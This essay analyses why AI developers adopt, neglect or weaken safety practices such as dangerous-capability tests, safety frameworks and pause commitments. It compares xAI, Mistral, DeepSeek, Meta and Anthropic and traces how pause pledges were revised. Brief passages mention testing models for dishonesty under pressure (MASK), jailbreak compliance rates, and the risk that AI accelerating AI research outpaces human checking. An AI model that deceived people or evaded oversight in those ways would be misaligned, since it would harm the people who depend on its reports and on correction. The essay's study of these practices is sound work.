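The correlation between developers' age and their scores is 0.53 after correcting for the three-way tie. Older developers tend to score higher, the opposite of what Horowitz's theory predicts. Anthropic is the main exception, and without it the correlation rises to 0.68.

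Nine companies are too few to support much of a conclusion, though. If age had nothing to do with safety, a correlation at least this far from zero would still occur by chance about one time in seven. The result also depends on which founding dates are used. Dating Google DeepMind, Alibaba Cloud and xAI from their parent companies (Google in 1998, Alibaba in 1999 and SpaceX in 2002) lowers the correlation to 0.31.

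Age is also mixed up with geography. Much of the overall pattern comes from two young companies outside the United States, DeepSeek and Mistral, whose low scores could have many causes besides their youth. Among the five American or American-owned developers, the correlation is exactly zero. Within the four that lead the index, younger companies score higher, from Anthropic (the youngest and best) to Meta (the oldest and worst), but xAI is younger still and scores far below them all. Among the 16 White House signatories, which range from IBM (1911) to Inflection (2022), the correlation is about 0.06, or practically nothing.

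So these data neither support nor refute the prediction about age. They fit worse with the version Horowitz fell back on in his dispute with Gilli and Gilli, which predicts that organizations founded *after* an innovation appears will adopt it most easily. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all started after OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages and begun hiring outside red-teamers. They could have built these practices in from the beginning, but they have the three lowest scores.

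Anthropic did build in safety practices. Its founders had learned how to do such work at OpenAI, and for two years they had no popular product to protect. Its youth may well have made this easier. But the three companies founded in 2023 had the same freedom and used it differently, so youth can at most have made adoption easier. Those three have also had less time than the other developers to adopt the practices, and they started out behind, which gave them more reason to hurry. As with the armed groups, nobody has measured how much each developer wants the practices.

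### What larger studies of firms find

Management researchers have tested a related idea, absorptive capacity, on far more organizations. Absorptive capacity is a firm's ability to recognize useful outside knowledge, take it in and use it commercially. The economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal introduced the term in 1989. They thought this ability depends largely on what a firm already knows, so a company with experts in a field can learn more about it from others than one with no knowledge of it.

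*The capacity to innovate* (Zou, Ertug and George, 2018) combined 241 studies of absorptive capacity. Across 82 results on age, covering almost 32,000 firms, older firms had slightly less of it (a correlation of −0.04). Age made a difference only among mature firms. Horowitz would expect older firms to have less, but the effect is tiny. Researchers would need about 4,900 firms to have a good chance of detecting it, so a sample of nine AI developers is far too small.

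Size had no overall effect either. Small firms seemed to gain a little absorptive capacity as they grew and larger firms to lose a little, but both effects were barely detectable in the data.

Absorptive capacity itself is more promising as an explanation. When researchers measured it with surveys, its correlation with innovation was 0.48. For new management practices, the kind of innovation most like a safety practice, it was 0.64, though this figure rests on only five results. These numbers are probably too high, because managers who think well of their company may rate it highly on both learning and innovation. With measures taken from company records, such as research spending, the correlation fell to 0.14, and in studies that followed firms over several years it was 0.04. Zou and colleagues also found a weaker link for radical innovations than for small improvements, and a binding safety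 framework would be a radical change for most developers.

Other reviews suggest that how a firm organizes itself matters more than what it spends. *In search of precision in absorptive capacity research* distinguishes a firm's investment in knowledge, its existing knowledge, and its procedures for spreading that knowledge internally. Investment, the one researchers measure most often, had the smallest average effect. *Does Innovation Mediate Firm Performance?*, which pooled 134 samples from studies published between 1980 and 2003, attributes most of the explainable differences in innovation to organizational capabilities and structure. Both results fit Nvidia's middling score.

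However, the definition of absorptive capacity includes commercial use, and dangerous-capability evaluations bring in little revenue. A firm could absorb a rival's training methods well and take no interest in its safety tests. DeepSeek is a plausible example, since it learns fast from published research. Some evidence suggests that the purpose of an innovation matters. *The Context-Dependent Role Of Innovation As A Mediator*, a review of 280 samples, reports quite different estimates for ordinary innovations and for environmental ones, which, like safety practices, tend to benefit people outside the firm. Findings about ordinary innovation may therefore not apply to safety practices.

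There is much less direct research on companies' adoption of responsible AI. Moreno and Aaronson (2025), in *Do AI Chatbot Firms Practice What They Preach?*, compared the stated principles behind ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok with the companies' documents and the chatbots' own answers. They found significant gaps between principles and practice. These gaps show that published principles are a poor measure of adoption, but four chatbots are too few to show which kinds of company have the widest gaps.

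### Safety staff, mission and legal form

If prior knowledge helps a firm learn, developers with many safety researchers should adopt more safety practices. The 2026 index fits this loosely. OpenAI and Anthropic each described several teams working on subjects such as interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and dangerous capabilities, and Meta named a team for preparedness, red-teaming and alignment. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Z.ai, the only company to give a headcount, reported more than ten technical staff, who work on immediate product safety, such as blocking jailbreaks.

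It is doubtful, though, that staffing causes adoption, because a developer needs safety staff to run the tests at all. Developers with evaluation teams would be expected to run more evaluations, whatever led them to adopt the practice. The useful measure would be how many safety researchers a company had before it adopted a practice, but companies rarely publish that.

Two indicators in the White House study come closer, but neither separates the strong companies from the weak ones. Apple got the point for advancing safety research because it publishes papers on the subject, but it still came last. Only Google and Inflection got the point for giving their trust and safety teams real authority. Inflection's team could block malicious users, but the company showed almost none of the other practices.

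Horowitz would also look at how each developer sees its critical task. Anthropic says it began as a safety research lab, so testing models for danger is part of its purpose and doesn't threaten anyone's idea of the company. At Nvidia, whose main business is chips, the same tests are a side issue. This probably helps explain why Anthropic adopts safety practices. The general rule is hard to test, because a company can state a mission without acting on it. OpenAI's mission is to make sure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, but its leaders can still override its safety advisers. Outsiders also lack the kind of internal documents that Horowitz used to judge armies.

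Legal form is easier to observe, but an unusual form is neither necessary nor sufficient for a high score. The top two companies both had one when Wang and colleagues scored them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns, and OpenAI was controlled by a nonprofit. Inflection was also a public benefit corporation, as was xAI until it gave up the status in 2024, yet neither was in the top two. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are ordinary shareholder companies and scored between 67% and 77%. An unusual legal form may still help a developer keep a practice that investors want to drop, but one year's scores can't show that.

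### Links to other adopters and closeness to the frontier

If tacit knowledge matters as much as Horowitz thinks, adopters should have connections to earlier adopters or other experts. Several do. Anthropic had founders from OpenAI and drew on METR's ideas for its first safety framework, and SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

But developers that adopted few safety practices have such connections too. Mistral's founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta, and Elon Musk helped to found OpenAI eight years before he started xAI. Horowitz's map of armed groups showed links only among adopters, and a similar map of AI companies would be misleading because it would leave out Mistral and xAI. The effect of these connections probably depends on who moves and when. Mistral's founders were experts in training models, and they left before either of their old employers had published a safety framework,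 so they could hardly have brought one with them.

Closeness to the technical frontier is more strongly associated with adoption. Both the Forum members and the four leaders in the 2026 index include the developers of the strongest models of 2024. This is to be expected because the most capable models are the first to need tests for dangerous abilities, governments and journalists watch their developers most closely, and a developer that is ahead can wait with less risk of falling behind. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten of the public ranking that the Future of Life Institute consulted in April 2026, and its score is among the lowest.

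Microsoft, the only Forum member without reported tests for severe risks, also fits the pattern. The researchers scored it on Phi-4, a small model far from the frontier, and Microsoft may have seen little need to test whether that model could help someone build a weapon.

xAI doesn't fit. Its Grok models have ranked among the strongest in the world, yet it reports much less testing than the leaders do. A frontier model gives its developer more reason to test for danger, but someone in the company still has to act on that reason.

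### Do careful companies join, or does joining make them careful?

Forum membership is more closely associated with high scores than any other characteristic in the White House study. The averages don't show whether joining the Forum would raise a low-scoring company's score, because they would be the same if membership had no effect and the Forum simply attracted companies that would have scored about 74% anyway.

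There is good evidence for this kind of selection. When the Forum started, it required members to develop frontier models and show a strong commitment to safety, which was meant to exclude careless companies. Its founders were also already doing much of the safety work. Microsoft had set up its AI red team in 2018 and OpenAI had been using outside red-teamers since 2022, so joining the Forum in July 2023 can't have caused either practice.

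Wang and colleagues similarly suspect that the first signatories' business practices already suited the commitments. They think this explanation is more likely than the first group's slightly longer time to publish evidence, because both groups had at least 15 months. The White House presumably began with the companies that were most prominent and most likely to agree.

All 16 companies also belonged to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which the government set up and which was much easier to join. Their scores ranged from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple, so belonging to an association doesn't produce high scores by itself. The Forum may have achieved more because it is smaller and its members share unpublished information, or it may only look more effective because it was more selective about its members.

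The four founding members averaged 78%, while Amazon and Meta, which joined in May 2024, each scored 67%. Longer membership in the Forum may have made the founders more careful, but the same gap would appear if the most careful companies had founded the Forum and slightly less careful ones had joined later.

Wang and colleagues scored each company only once. Scores from before and after a company joined the Forum would be much better evidence, but even those would be hard to interpret for Amazon and Meta. Both signed the Seoul pledge the same month they joined, so a later improvement could have come from either. The best test would compare two similar developers, one that joins the Forum without making any new promise to a government and one that stays out.

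## Are laggards unable or unwilling?

Some developers that lack a safety practice are unable to carry it out, and others are unwilling. A list of non-adopters doesn't distinguish the two groups, as Gilli and Gilli's dispute with Horowitz showed. Developers' behavior over time is more informative, and it suggests that xAI and Mistral have been mostly unwilling, and that Meta began to catch up because its priorities changed rather than because it got richer. DeepSeek has disclosed too little for a confident answer.

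### Four explanations

The best argument that laggards lack capacity is that experience takes time to acquire, even for a company with enough money. A developer may have the budget for an uplift trial but no staff who know how to design one, recruit the biologists and judge the results before launch. Companies founded in 2023 have had little time to build such a team.

According to the weak-incentives argument, even careful and competent organizations can lag on safety. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, blames competition and a lack of regulation. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) quotes him as saying that even companies with the best intentions have an incentive to "always rush out new products before the competitor does". A chief executive who wants more testing may still cut it if every week of delay loses customers.

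Leaders may also doubt the risk. If they think that no current model could help anyone build a weapon, paying experts to test for that ability looks like a waste of money. Or they may accept that AI is dangerous but doubt that tests and filters make it safer. Either doubt makes the company less likely to adopt these practices.

Finally, a practice may not fit the way a developer does business, as staged deployment doesn't fit a company that publishes its weights.

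The four explanations affect different parts of the adoption condition. A lack of capacity raises the cost of a practice, and weak incentives lower the penalty for skipping it or raise the cost of delay. Skeptical leaders see little benefit in the practice, and a poor fit means the organization must change more to adopt it. Each explanation also predicts different behavior.

| Explanation | What the developer should do | What would count against it |
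|---|---|---|
| Lack of capacity | Try the practice, do it badly, accept help and improve as it hires | It does equally difficult work for other purposes |
| Weak incentives | Adopt when a law or customer demands it, whoever is in charge | Developers under the same pressure behave very differently |
| Doubtful leaders | Skip even cheap practices, and change course when the leaders change | It spends heavily on a practice that nobody requires |
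| Poor fit with the business | Skip only the practices that clash with how it releases models | It also skips practices that fit |

A developer that dropped a practice is especially informative, because it must once have been able to carry it out. Lost capacity could explain the change if its testers resigned first, but not if managers dismissed them or stopped asking for their results.

Inability and unwillingness can also reinforce each other. A leader who doubts the risk won't hire evaluators, and a few years later the company may be unable to run the tests. An outsider looking at the company then will see that it lacks capacity, although the original cause was its leader's lack of interest.

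### xAI

xAI is the closest of the low scorers to a developer that dropped its practices. In February 2025 xAI (2025) published a draft safety framework that applied only to future models "not currently in development". It gave example limits for several tests, left the real ones blank and promised an update within three months. The update took six. In the meantime xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, the document in which developers usually report their safety tests, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, described. The company said that it had tested the model internally.

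xAI (2025) set two numerical conditions for release in its full framework of August 2025. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, which compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie. The blogger ailabwatch objected in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that MASK has almost nothing to do with the kind of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe.

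The August framework was weak, but it shows that xAI knew whom to ask for help. The company had written its biology questions with SecureBio and consulted experts at the research organization RAND and the U.S. standards agency NIST. It also cited independent assessments of how well its models could hack. Three months later it released Grok 4.1. The Future of Life Institute found no report of outside testing for that model, so xAI had either dropped the tests or stopped mentioning them.

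Former staff have given two accounts of what happened inside xAI. The first is from Devin Kim, an engineer who sued the company in June 2026 and now heads the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim alleges that Musk expected proper safety testing but that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder and Kim's supervisor, refused to allow it. Kim says Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to the company's leaders on safety.

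In the other account, Musk is to blame. In The Verge's *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, a former employee said that the company had let its safety team go and that little safety review remained. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* repeats another claim from the same reporting, that Musk saw safety measures as censorship and pushed for a less restricted model.

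Both accounts are allegations from people who left, one of whom is seeking damages. They disagree about who was responsible, but in both, managers turned down safety work that staff were ready to do. Neither describes a company that tried to test its models but was unable to.

Lack of capacity may have become a real problem at xAI in 2026. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reports that half of the founding team had left by February, and The Next Web (2026) reported in late March that all of Musk's co-founders had gone. The Future of Life Institute sent out its survey three weeks later, and for the first time xAI did not answer it. The company could have refused, or it may have had nobody left whose job was to reply.

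Yet xAI published more safety results after the departures. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, covers weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. It came out two months before the Institute's deadline for evidence, but the Institute graded the older Grok 4.1. The F therefore partly describes an earlier state of the company. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), published in July, reports that the model complied with 0.73% of forbidden requests when testers used jailbreaks.

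The Grok 4.5 document is also the best evidence about motive. xAI tested how well the model could do the work of xAI's engineers, such as finding faults in training runs and building new evaluations. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta treat this ability as a possible danger and test for it, because AI that speeds up AI research could advance faster than people can check it. xAI put its results under the heading "R&D Enablement" and presented a high score as an advantage. The Institute had criticized xAI for having no data on AI research. The company was evidently able to produce such data, but used it to show how useful the model was.

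Outside testing follows a similar pattern. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026) credits about a dozen outside organizations with running benchmarks of coding, office work and engineering. A company that can arrange this could also have a few specialists test for dangerous abilities.

xAI's thresholds have changed too. On a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, the February 2025 draft gave 65% as an example of a limit. Grok 4.5 scored 90.9% with its safeguards on. xAI called the model's knowledge "sub-threshold", but the framework then in force, which xAI (2026) issued on June 30, contains no numerical threshold. That framework does make evaluations a condition of release, which is the link the Institute had found missing. But xAI decides for itself which risks are acceptable, so outsiders can't tell what result would stop a launch.

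The timing of these documents best fits the explanation that incentives were weak. In its framework of December 30, 2025, xAI (2025) said that it was complying with California's new AI transparency law. It took much of the vocabulary in its June framework from the European Union's code of practice. Customers may also be adding some pressure. In *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, Deutscher (2026) reports that the company claimed record scores for Grok 4.7 on two tests of how well models block malicious biology and hacking requests, one of which, HackerBench, is xAI's own.

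In 2025, xAI was fairly clearly unwilling rather than unable to adopt safety practices. This is less certain for 2026, because a company that loses its founders and much of its safety staff may struggle to run the harder evaluations even if it wants to.

### Mistral

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute judged Mistral the most dismissive of extreme risks among the nine developers, and wrote that its leaders consistently play them down. In a statement quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral defended itself by saying that open weights let businesses build in the controls they need. It added that it is also risky for a handful of companies to decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone, and that the remedy is open models under independent scrutiny.

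Outside scrutiny is an advantage of open weights. Anyone can study a downloaded model for as long as they like, rather than for the few weeks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind allow. Mistral also can't stop them from publishing what they find. But most of this scrutiny comes after release, when Mistral can no longer withdraw the model.

The argument about customers' controls is weaker, because someone who wants to misuse a downloaded model can leave those controls out.

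Mistral worries about concentrated power. In effect, it is saying that it has different priorities, and a low score on a safety index doesn't prove them wrong. Still, these priorities are compatible with testing a model before release. If Mistral published its own dangerous-capability results, outsiders would have more to scrutinize and would depend less on a company's private judgment.

The business model does not seem to be the main obstacle. If it were, Mistral would skip only the practices that conflict with it, such as staged access, and would put more effort into evaluations before release. Mistral has published neither evaluations nor a framework, even though it also sells closed models. Google and Meta have both released open-weight models and published frameworks.

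Lack of capacity isn't a convincing explanation either, at least for why Mistral hasn't published a framework. METR's list of developers with published frameworks includes Magic and Cohere, which are also much smaller than Google or Microsoft. Cohere's framework is thin, but Mistral hasn't published even that much, despite METR's offer of help.

Incentives explain part of the record. Signing the Seoul pledge took Mistral very little effort, and the company faced no obvious penalty for missing the deadline. But Mistral came last even though it is based in the European Union, which has some of the most demanding AI rules in the world. If legal pressure alone were enough, Mistral should have moved before most of its American rivals.

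I therefore have moderate confidence that the best explanation for Mistral is that its leaders doubt the value of safety practices. This fits the company's habit of skipping even steps that take few resources. According to the Institute, Mistral also disclaims responsibility for how customers deploy its systems in its military work, and leaders who think safety is the customer's job would see little reason to run the tests themselves. The main weakness of this explanation is that it rests on the reviewers' reading of public statements, and Mistral didn't answer the survey. If the company began to publish evaluations once European regulators enforced their rules, with the same people in charge, weak incentives would be the better explanation.

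### DeepSeek

DeepSeek has published some safety tests, but not the most relevant kind. In a 2025 *Nature* article, its researchers compared their R1 model with rival models on several safety tests and judged that, without added filters, R1 was about as safe as OpenAI's GPT-4o. Most of these tests measured how the model responded to harmful or biased requests. They didn't measure how much R1 could help someone who had removed its refusals, which anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to do.

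The Future of Life Institute found no results from dangerous-capability tests for DeepSeek's newer V4. DeepSeek can clearly run question sets and publish the results. It may be unable to run a human uplift trial, and it may be reluctant to use scarce computer chips for tests. There is no evidence that it has tried and failed.

DeepSeek's silence makes its case harder to judge than Mistral's. The Institute's reviewers disagreed about how to treat silence in the governance domain. Some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation against whistleblowers.

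DeepSeek also stays quiet about other subjects. American officials accuse DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba of supporting the Chinese military. The Institute records public denials from Z.ai and Alibaba but none from DeepSeek. If the company doesn't answer even an accusation this serious, its silence about safety tests is weaker evidence that it never ran them.

Comparing DeepSeek with Z.ai and Alibaba helps separate the effects of the national setting from those of DeepSeek's own choices. All three release open-weight models and work under the same national laws. Z.ai answered the survey and described its safety staff, and Alibaba reported more than its peers about its models' misaligned behavior, so Chinese companies can disclose more than DeepSeek does. But none of the three has published a dangerous-capability evaluation or a safety framework. They probably share a reason for this, most likely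 that no binding national rule requires either one.

Weak incentives are thus the best guess for DeepSeek, but confidence should be low. Outside researchers could test V4 to learn what it can do, but not what DeepSeek knew when it released the model. A detailed account from a current or former employee would help more, because it could show whether anyone proposed such tests and, if so, whether managers rejected them or staff couldn't carry them out.

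### Meta

Meta's improvement allows a comparison of the same company at two points in time. In December 2025 it ranked sixth of eight and was the only American company that hadn't answered the Institute's survey, as Kulp reported. By July 2026 it ranked fourth of nine and had answered.

Meta's rise in rank exaggerates its improvement, because xAI and Z.ai, which had been ahead of it, both got lower grades, while Meta's own grade rose only from D to D+. Meta's testing of Muse Spark and the protections it added as a result are better evidence of progress.

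In mid-2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, moved the company's AI work into a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and put Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, in charge. Meta also recruited researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In November Yann LeCun, its longtime chief AI scientist and one of the best-known skeptics of extinction risk from AI, announced he was leaving. The new framework and the Muse Spark safety report followed in the first half of 2026. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute noticed a shift in Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI after the change of leadership.

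This sequence fits the idea that leaders' beliefs matter, but other causes changed at about the same time. Muse Spark was capable enough to cross one of Meta's risk thresholds, so the company's own rules required it to act. American and European legal deadlines were approaching. The new recruits may also have increased Meta's capacity by bringing tacit knowledge from companies that already ran these tests.

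The change in leadership also doesn't explain Meta's first framework, which the company published in February 2025, before the reorganization, when LeCun was still chief scientist. The Seoul pledge of May 2024, which set a deadline for frameworks, is a more likely reason.

Lack of money does not explain Meta's delay. It was one of the richest companies in the world throughout this period and could have paid eight outside testers in 2024 as easily as in 2026. The most likely explanation (moderate confidence) is that its priorities changed, though new leaders, a stronger model and approaching laws could each have caused that change.

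Meta has improved its testing more than its rules about who may stop a release. The reviewers complained that its framework gives the board no power over deployment and does not disclose its thresholds. They also criticized Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which bars someone from criticizing the company, and for other efforts to suppress dissent. Meta's slower progress on release rules fits the expectation that binding frameworks are the last of the four practices to spread. A lack of money or skill is unlikely to be the reason, since giving a board the power to stop a release costs almost nothing.

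### Leaders' beliefs and founding missions

A leader's fear of AI is not enough to make a company adopt safety practices. Musk has called AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons, as Nolan notes, yet xAI is not near the top of the rankings. According to Claims Journal, he presented xAI at its founding as a safer alternative to OpenAI. He also supported SB 1047, a proposed California law on AI safety, although the Future of Life Institute found that his company was largely silent on policy.

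Musk may believe that AI is dangerous but doubt that the usual precautions help. xAI describes its mission as understanding the universe through "maximally truth-seeking" AI. Someone who thinks an honest, curious AI is the best protection may see filters and refusals as damage to the model, which would fit the former employee's claim about censorship. This is an inference about Musk's reasoning, and it rests partly on an anonymous source. If it is right, the leaders of both xAI and Mistral see little value in the usual precautions, even though Musk fears AI and Mistral's leaders mostly don't.

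Founding missions are a poor guide for the same reason. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all began with a promise to make AI safer or more beneficial, but Anthropic ranks first, OpenAI second and xAI seventh. A mission probably has more effect when the founders give specific people the job and authority to carry it out. Anthropic has an executive who makes the final judgment about test results. The Institute's reviewers found no defined decision-maker at xAI and no advisory or oversight body.

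A decision that loses a company money is better evidence of what its leaders believe than a mission statement. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. Anthropic refused because it objected to autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract. The refusal shows that Anthropic's leaders would give up revenue to keep a limit they had set, though it isn't one of the four safety practices. Not all the evidence favors the company. When journalists later asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he didn't know how the military had used the model.

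Even leaders who believe in the danger say that competition limits what they can do. In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has also said that he would support a pause. All three made their support conditional on competitors in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under terms that everyone can verify. Their support for a pause suggests that they believe in the risk, which probably helps explain why they adopted safety practices at all. The condition suggests that they also face competitive pressure, which weakens their incentives and helps explain why they won't go further alone.

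## Why do adopters weaken practices or keep them only on paper?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all published rules for stopping work on a dangerous model, and by mid-2026 all four had weakened them. A lack of capacity explains little of this, because the companies could write the rules and run the tests behind them. Competition explains it better. Sociologists also argue that organizations adopt some practices mainly to be respected and don't let them interfere with daily work, which fits parts of the record but explains the weakened rules less well than competition does.

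### Adopting a practice to be respected

John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organizations have many of their offices, plans and procedures because people expect a proper organization to have them. These make an organization legitimate in the eyes of funders, recruits and regulators, even if they do nothing for its work.

Meyer and Rowan thought that when a respected procedure gets in the way of the work, organizations often respond by "decoupling", which means they publicly keep the procedure while staff carry on as before. They also avoid measurements that would reveal the gap. A hospital, for example, counts the patients it treats rather than the ones it cures. Nobody has to be lying, because managers and inspectors can assume in good faith that everyone is doing their job.

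In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organizations in the same field become similar because of pressure from governments and others they depend on, copying by managers who aren't sure what works, and professionals' shared training. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks broadly similar to its own within a few months. Nobody could yet know whether such frameworks worked, and that uncertainty may have encouraged copying, but the two companies may also have simply thought the frameworks were a good idea.

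A reputation for responsible practices can help an AI developer recruit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when someone joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. After a few recruits have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. But recruits can read an announcement much more easily than they can find out whether a practice affects decisions, so a rival might compete for them by adopting the practice only on paper.

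Horowitz's theory also predicts partial adoption, but with gaps in different places. A developer that lacks capacity would fall short on the hardest parts of a practice, as Anthropic did with its incomplete evaluations in 2024. A developer that mainly wants respect would fall short on the parts outsiders can't see, even easy ones, and would have little reason to improve until somebody checked. xAI's 2025 thresholds, which had no procedure connecting them to a release, look more like the second case.

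Neither explanation predicts that a company will weaken its promises in public. A developer that never meant to keep a promise would do better to leave it alone and keep getting credit for it, because rewriting it brings bad publicity. When Anthropic weakened its promises, the Wall Street Journal ran the headline "Anthropic Dials Back AI Safety Commitments", as quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic's managers probably thought they might have to obey the old wording, or that breaking it would be worse than changing it, so the old promises probably had some force.

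### How the pledges to pause changed

| Developer | Earlier rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023: pause training if safety procedures fall behind | February 2026: promise to delay only in two situations, both defined by what competitors do |
| OpenAI | December 2023: stop developing a model whose risk remains "critical" despite safeguards | April 2025: may relax requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
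| Google DeepMind | May 2024: put a model on hold, or add protections, if it reaches a warning level before safeguards are ready | February 2025: following the framework may depend on whether other developers adopt similar rules |
| Meta | February 2025: stop developing a model that reaches "critical" risk | By July 2026: weakened, according to the Future of Life Institute |

Anthropic's policy has changed most often, and the company publishes a log of the changes. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original rule of September 19, 2023. The rule required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

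Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, dated October 15, 2024, kept the commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards" but loosened much of the detail. Anthropic had previously promised to run a full round of tests after every three months of improvements to a model. It now allowed six months, saying the shorter interval had led its teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. It also stopped specifying its tests in advance, because the best ones changed too quickly.

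Anthropic made two smaller revisions in 2025. On March 31, it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. On May 14, it removed sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who wants to steal a model, from the list of attackers that its third-level security had to stop. It first used that level of protection the same month.

With the May change, Anthropic appears to have weakened a standard just before it had to meet it. The company argued that the danger at that level came mostly from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and that theft by a few employees would add little. That argument is reasonable for biological weapons, but the timing suggests that Anthropic examined the standard's requirements more closely once it had to comply, as the capacity explanation would predict.

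Version 3.0 (February 24, 2026) removed the general promise to pause. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally". It still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could dramatically speed up AI research.

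In one of these situations, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In the other, Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can already make that case. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

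These clauses don't commit Anthropic to any delay in the situation that worries most people, in which several developers are close together and at least one is careless. On April 2, 2026, Anthropic added that it might pause in other circumstances too. By version 3.4, dated July 8, it said that it would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even when neither clause applies. Anthropic could keep this promise by considering a pause and deciding against it.

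Anthropic added one check against using competitors as an excuse. If the main argument for going ahead is that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, its chief executive, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate body that helps choose the board) must all approve the decision. Anthropic must also publish its analysis of the competition.

OpenAI's clause also has conditions. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Meta's threshold depended on rivals' models from the start. In its 2025 framework, a model counted as "critical" only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a rival's equally dangerous model could keep Meta's below the threshold.

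### Would stopping alone make anyone safer?

Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective-action problem. The total risk depends on every developer, so if one pauses and the others don't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but said it wanted to prepare for it.

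Anthropic's other reasons have more to do with ability. It had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that stronger models were available before the studies ended. Some of the protections planned for later models might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

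A company that can't build the necessary security can still stop training, which takes very little skill and is what the old rule required. But because the security is hard to build, Anthropic might have had to pause for a long time, and it wasn't willing to promise that because of competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and adds that Google DeepMind's chief executive had expressed similar concerns. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 people at leading AI companies wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

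Whether stopping alone would backfire depends on how rivals respond. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful developer's models add 2 percentage points to the chance of a catrastrophe and its rivals' models add 3. If the careful developer stops, its 2 points disappear, but its rivals may win its customers and hire its staff, and so build dangerous models sooner. Stopping lowers the total risk as long as the rivals' share rises by less than 2 points.

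Nobody has measured that rise. It is probably small for a pause of a few weeks, since rivals can't gain much in that time, but it could be large if the leading careful developer withdrew for good. Anthropic's argument is therefore much stronger against an open-ended pause than against a short one with a definite purpose. Every developer that thinks it is more careful than the others can also make this argument, and if they all accept it, none of them will pause.

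Critics answer that the rivals' behavior can change, and that a company that keeps a difficult promise makes it easier for others to do the same. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and asks, "If Anthropic can’t make the commitment, why should anyone else?" The Future of Life Institute reports that its reviewers thought the four companies' retreats had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". It also notes that the companies' proposals for a joint pause don't define what would trigger one, what would end it or who would decide.

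People disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, because they disagree about how binding the old version was. An Anthropic insider argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the policy always allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The insider concedes that people could easily have thought the promise was binding. A critic quoted in LessWrong's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replies that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that it was. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, also describe the old rule as a commitment to pause.

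The insider is probably right about the text, but the critic's complaint is stronger. A promise that the company can revise whenever competition gets tough provides little protection in the situation it was written for. Anyone who relied on what employees said had good reason to expect more protection.

### The training delay of November 2026

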